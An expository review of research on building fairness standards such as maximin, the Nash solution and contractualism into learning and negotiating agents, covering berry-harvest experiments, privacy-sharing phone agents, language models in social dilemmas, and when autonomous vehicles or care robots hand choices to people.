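Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built maximin into agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Four agents live on a grid with 12 berries. They can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. An agent's health falls at every step and rises when it eats, and the agent dies if its health reaches 0. An agent's well-being is the time it has left to live, calculated from its health and the berries it carries. Every agent can see the others' well-being.

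Woodgate and colleagues used two scenarios with unequal access to food. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots grow more than others. In the capabilities harvest, tall agents see only the berries in trees and short agents see only those on the ground.

After each action, a maximin agent's program checks the lowest well-being in the group. It adds 0.4 to the agent's reward if the action raised that minimum, and subtracts 0.4 if the agent could have raised it but didn't. The comparison agents learn in the same way without this adjustment. They also earn a reward for throwing berries, so they aren't purely selfish.

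The table shows the immediate rewards for an agent that has a berry to spare when another agent is worst off.

| Action | Comparison agent | Maximin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Throw it to the worst-off agent | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

Woodgate and colleagues cut the maximin agents' basic reward for eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 so that these agents would not receive more reward overall. The maximin adjustment makes throwing the berry more rewarding than eating it, but if the adjustment were below 0.15, eating would still be more rewarding. Maximin therefore influences these agents' choices, but a large enough reward for something else could outweigh it.

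### Results of the harvests

The table shows averages over 2,000 runs of up to 50 steps. The Gini index measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one agent has everything.

| Measure | Allotments, comparison | Allotments, maximin | Capabilities, comparison | Capabilities, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being of the worst-off | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
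| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Berries eaten by the worst-off | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Steps survived | 47.4 | 48.2 | 38.1 | 40.5 |

In the allotments, the worst-off agent's well-being was about 50% higher with maximin, inequality was half as great, and total well-being was 16% higher. The agents also developed norms of helping. Woodgate and colleagues counted a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. One helping norm was to throw a berry when in good health, carrying berries and near an agent with low well-being. The maximin agents used their helping norms more often than the comparison agents did, by about 60% in the allotments and about 80% in the capabilities harvest.

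The gains in berries eaten, by the worst-off agent or in total, were not statistically significant. Well-being includes the berries an agent is carrying, so a thrown berry improves the score before anyone eats it. The lower reward for eating may also explain part of the difference, since it makes throwing more attractive by comparison even without the adjustment.

The published settings also do not seem to match the results. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps, yet some runs ended early, which happens only when all the agents have died. At least one of these settings is probably a misprint, so the comparison between the two kinds of agent is more informative than the absolute numbers.

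In these harvest scenarios, protecting the worst-off did not reduce the total. It does in the delivery van example, where moving from A to B gives the school 4 more points but takes 7 from the other two. The harvests therefore don't show how much the agents would give up for the worst-off when helping them reduces the total.

### Agents that miss their own target

*Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) compares several standards in another berry game, in which each agent can pick only one colour of berry and some colours are more plentiful. One group, the egoist agents, received no ethical adjustment. A second group received an adjustment for improving the total, a third for improving the position of the worst-off, and a fourth for improving equality. A fifth group received the average of those three adjustments.

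| Agents' standard | Inequality (Gini) | Berries of the worst-off | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Greatest total | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Equality | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| Combination | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

The maximin agents collected the most berries in total but did barely more for the worst-off than the egoists did. The agents that aimed for equality did the most for the worst-off. These results are preliminary and don't include a measure of variation between runs.

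The size of the adjustment may be part of the reason, because it depends only on whether an action improved or worsened the agent's chosen measure. An agent that aims for the greatest total gets the same bonus for a tiny gain as for a huge one. Whatever the cause, training agents on maximin doesn't guarantee that the worst-off are protected, so designers who want that outcome have to check for it.

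### Weighing one person's privacy against another's pleasure

Agents can also apply a standard without learning it from rewards. In the earlier paper *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed phone agents that weigh the values of everyone a decision affects. In their example, Frank meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank enjoys sharing his location online and has promised to tell his mother, Grace, where he is. Harold wants privacy. Frank's agent can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

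Each person gives each value a weight. Harold gives privacy a weight of 4, Frank gives pleasure and recognition 2 each, and every other value has a weight of 1. For each option, the agent calculates how far each value falls short of the best available result. The shortfall equals the value's full weight if the option is the worst for that value, and 0 if it is the best.

| Share with | Frank's shortfall | Harold's shortfall | Total | Largest on any one value |
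|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Sharing with everyone gives the smallest total shortfall, while sharing only with Grace gives the smallest single shortfall. Elessar converts both columns to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, which ranks sharing only with Grace first. Sharing with everyone would rank first if the total had more than three-quarters of the weight.

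The last column shows the worst loss on any one value, although Ajmeri and colleagues describe it as the worst loss to any individual. When the agent shares only with Grace, Frank loses a total of 5 points across three values, more than Harold loses under any option. A rule that protected whoever lost the most overall would reject this choice. The method therefore favours people with one overriding concern over people with several moderate ones.

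To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 students about their privacy preferences and simulated 580 users based on the answers. They compared Elessar with agents that followed only the phone owner's preferences, chose the most restrictive option, or followed the majority.

| Method | Average experience | Worst experience |
|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.31 | −0.57 |
| Majority | 1.28 | −1.15 |
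| Phone owner only | 1.23 | −1.14 |
| Most restrictive | 1.07 | −1.55 |

The most restrictive method produced the worst experience, because some people need to share their location, for instance when they are caught in a hurricane. In a simulated group of people who cared little about privacy, the majority method produced a slightly better average experience than Elessar, but Elessar still did better for the worst-off.

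### Comparing needs and exaggerating them

Maximin and the greatest total both depend on comparing one agent's points with another's. If the school measured its benefits in units ten times smaller, its scores would be 10, 50 and 40. Timetable B would then have the greatest total, and maximin would select A, which leaves the school with almost nothing. The Nash solution would still select C.

Designers can avoid part of this problem by measuring something that means much the same for everyone, such as health or hours without electricity. That works less well when agents want different kinds of things. The Nash solution avoids the comparison but protects the worst-off less. In the original table, C leaves the school with 4 points instead of 5.

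An agent can also gain by exaggerating its need. If the bakery's agent claims that B is worth only 3 points to it, B appears to leave someone with 3 points, while C appears to leave everyone with at least 4. A maximin program would then choose C. The bakery gets 9 points instead of 6, and the school loses a point. Frank could do something similar in Elessar, where users set their own weights. If he raised his weight for pleasure from 2 to 5, his agent would share Harold's location with everyone.

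Checking claims against evidence is the best protection, and the berry agents could see each other's well-being directly. Limiting the total weight each person can assign would also help, but Frank could still assign most of his total to pleasure. An agent might also get help without lying. If a berry agent stopped foraging, it would soon be the worst-off, and the others would have a reason to feed it, because they are programmed to respond to how badly off an agent is but not to why.

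### Ethics or incentives

Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and call this partly unavoidable. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an agent that always cooperates gets 0 points against a partner that always defects.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine language models behave when the ethical choice earns them fewer points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, with and without a moral context, against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies choose whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy.

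All nine models cooperated more when the game had a moral context, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, while that of Qwen-3-235B, an open model, rose only from 0% to 8%. GPT-4o's payoff score also fell from 80 to 32, but this adds little evidence because the score is close to 100 minus the cooperation rate. The score compares each payoff with the best and worst available against the opponent's move, and in these games full cooperation scores 0 and full defection scores 100.

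A separate test included games in which a payoff below a threshold eliminated the agent. In rounds with that risk, GPT-4o stayed above the threshold every time without a moral context but only 54% of the time with one. Newer models may behave differently, but any agent that cooperates unconditionally in these games risks elimination.

Tewolde and colleagues argue for relying on incentives instead. Developers can train or prompt a model to be considerate, but this protects others only if every developer and user chooses to. Agents that do well for their owners may also displace more generous ones, as happened to GPT-4o in the simulated selection described earlier. With mediators or contracts, the same selection favoured cooperation among agents that pursued only their own points. In their written reasoning, the agents rarely mentioned unequal outcomes or social norms. This is strong evidence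 that cooperation does not require ethical agents, at least when a mediator or contract is available and someone enforces it.

But incentives don't determine which form of cooperation the agents should choose. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem covers any outcome that every agent prefers to an existing equilibrium. If leaving the van parked is an equilibrium, a contract could sustain A, B or C. A selfish bakery and café would push for A, and the school might accept it because 1 point is better than none.

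Incentives also protect only those who can affect the agents' payoffs. In Backmann and colleagues' privacy game, watchdogs notice if both companies violate users' privacy, and both lose customers, so they have a reason to sign a contract against it. If nobody noticed and both made more money, they would have no reason to sign, and users would need an ethical standard or a law to protect them.

A platform could combine the two approaches by using an ethical standard to choose the timetable and a contract to enforce it. For example, it could offer the three agents only timetable B, with a fine for taking the van out of turn. Even a selfish bakery would sign, because 6 points is better than what it would get if the van stayed parked. The platform would need the authority to exclude other timetables, and it would need to justify its choice of standard.

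Ethical agents without such protection don't always lose. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated language-model agents with different moral types. Agents that helped everyone survived in 4 of 8 basic runs, while agents that favoured their relatives exploited this help and survived in 6. When agents could not see one another's moral type, those that helped everyone survived in all 4 runs. There were too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

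Altruistic agents can also do badly when nobody exploits them. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, language-model agents instructed to be altruistic sometimes took so little from a shared resource that they starved. Woodgate and Ajmeri's harvest experiments placed maximin agents only with other maximin agents, so they don't show how a maximin agent would fare among egoists. Woodgate and Ajmeri list societies of agents with different standards as future work.

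### Standards that nobody could reasonably reject

Agents' principals may also disagree about the standard itself. Woodgate and Ajmeri averaged several standards, but the designers choose that compromise, and a principal who rejects one of the standards has no say in it.

*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) instead lets the parties bring their own ethical theories. It combines the norms of everyone with a stake in an agent's decision, which for a smart home could include the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the three steps. The program first checks whether the parties' arguments already settle the matter, using the kind of argumentation described earlier. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms and checks whether their joint knowledge settles it. If that also fails, it applies a rule about which party takes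 precedence in the situation.

An early version of this design counts a decision as ethical if all users agree on it. Ajmeri and colleagues object that such a decision is not necessarily fair to them. *The Jiminy Advisor* itself lists fair treatment of all the parties as an open challenge. In the van example, an agreement on timetable A could be unfair to the school, which might accept it only because it has no better alternative.

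Contractualism, a family of ethical theories, addresses this by asking what people could reasonably accept under fair conditions, which may differ from what they would accept under pressure. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is permissible if people can justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) turns this into a test for AI agents, which consider a principle from each affected party's point of view and ask whether anyone has sufficient reason to reject it. A valid reason must satisfy three conditions:

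- It is personal, meaning that it concerns how the principle affects someone's own life.
- It is individual, so people cannot add their small complaints together to outweigh one person's large one.
- It is generic, meaning that it would apply to anyone in that position and does not depend on one person's unusual tastes.

A simple way to apply the test to the van is to measure each agent's complaint by the points it loses compared with its best timetable. Under A, the school loses 4 points. Under B, the bakery loses 4 and the café 3. Under C, the largest loss is the café's 3 points, so the test selects C. But the school's complaint about A arguably deserves more weight than the bakery's about B, because A leaves the school with 1 point while B leaves the bakery with 6. If complaints from the badly off count for enough, the test selects B, as maximin does. Applying contractualism therefore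 requires judging which complaints are reasonable.

Under this test, the interests of people without an agent also count. In the earlier dispute over medical records, telling patients about a search left the hospital and the agency each one point worse off, while keeping it secret left the patients 4 points worse off. The patients' complaint is stronger than either organisation's, so the secret version fails the test.

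*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that although people may never agree, AI systems can follow norms that people would hypothetically agree on. It adds that when a system barely affects outsiders, people who disagree lose only the gains from cooperation. In other cases, disagreement can lead to destructive conflict or let some people exploit others, so hypothetical agreement matters more.

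Working out a hypothetical agreement can take a lot of computation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from an ideal negotiation between rational people with perfect information and unlimited time. No real system can carry that out, so the paper proposes approximations that balance accuracy against the computation they require. For instance, an agent that books a van might follow a simple rule on an ordinary day and consider everyone's complaints in detail only when a delivery is urgent. But if the agent misjudges what the school would accept, the school never gets to correct it, so a simulated agreement is easier to trust when the people it concerns can see it and object.

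### Which choices should go to a person

An agent must recognise a conflict before it can hand it over. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal model to help designers of self-driving vehicles find conflicts in advance. The model describes each agent by its goals, its possible actions and its beliefs, which may be wrong. A conflict arises when an agent, given its beliefs, has no strategy that clearly serves its goals best.

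To represent values, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. This agent cannot block the vehicle's actions, so the vehicle can always disregard it. It remains an open question how often the vehicle may do so and still count as aligned with those values.

Suppose a car passes cyclists at a legal distance that still frightens them. Its goals are to save time and avoid causing discomfort, but it has no information that the cyclists are uncomfortable. Designers can show cyclists simulations of such encounters and learn that splashing water or noise also matters. The designers can then improve the car's beliefs with better sensors, remove close overtaking from its possible actions, or give travel time a lower priority among its goals.

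For conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues propose specifying when the car may decide alone. In their example, a car in normal highway traffic can choose between saving time, reducing emissions and helping traffic flow. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the journey will exceed that limit, it asks the driver. If it is 70% confident that it will have to leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. Rakow and colleagues report no experiments with this design.

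Other choices depend on how much harm a delay could cause. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, consider a care robot that gives medication and must weigh respect for a patient's autonomy against preventing harm. What the robot should do depends on whether the medication is critical and how urgently the patient needs it. The researchers use input from the people concerned to map the decision, then write it as rules with exceptions. Under such a rule, the robot might accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin tablet but call a nurse if the patient refuses heart medication.

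The nurse or driver also needs time to answer. Rakow and colleagues want the car to explain the conflict to whoever takes over, estimate the last moment when an answer would still be useful, and prepare a manoeuvre that limits the harm in case no answer comes. The designers have to decide beforehand what counts as the least harmful manoeuvre, so they cannot leave every choice between values to the driver.
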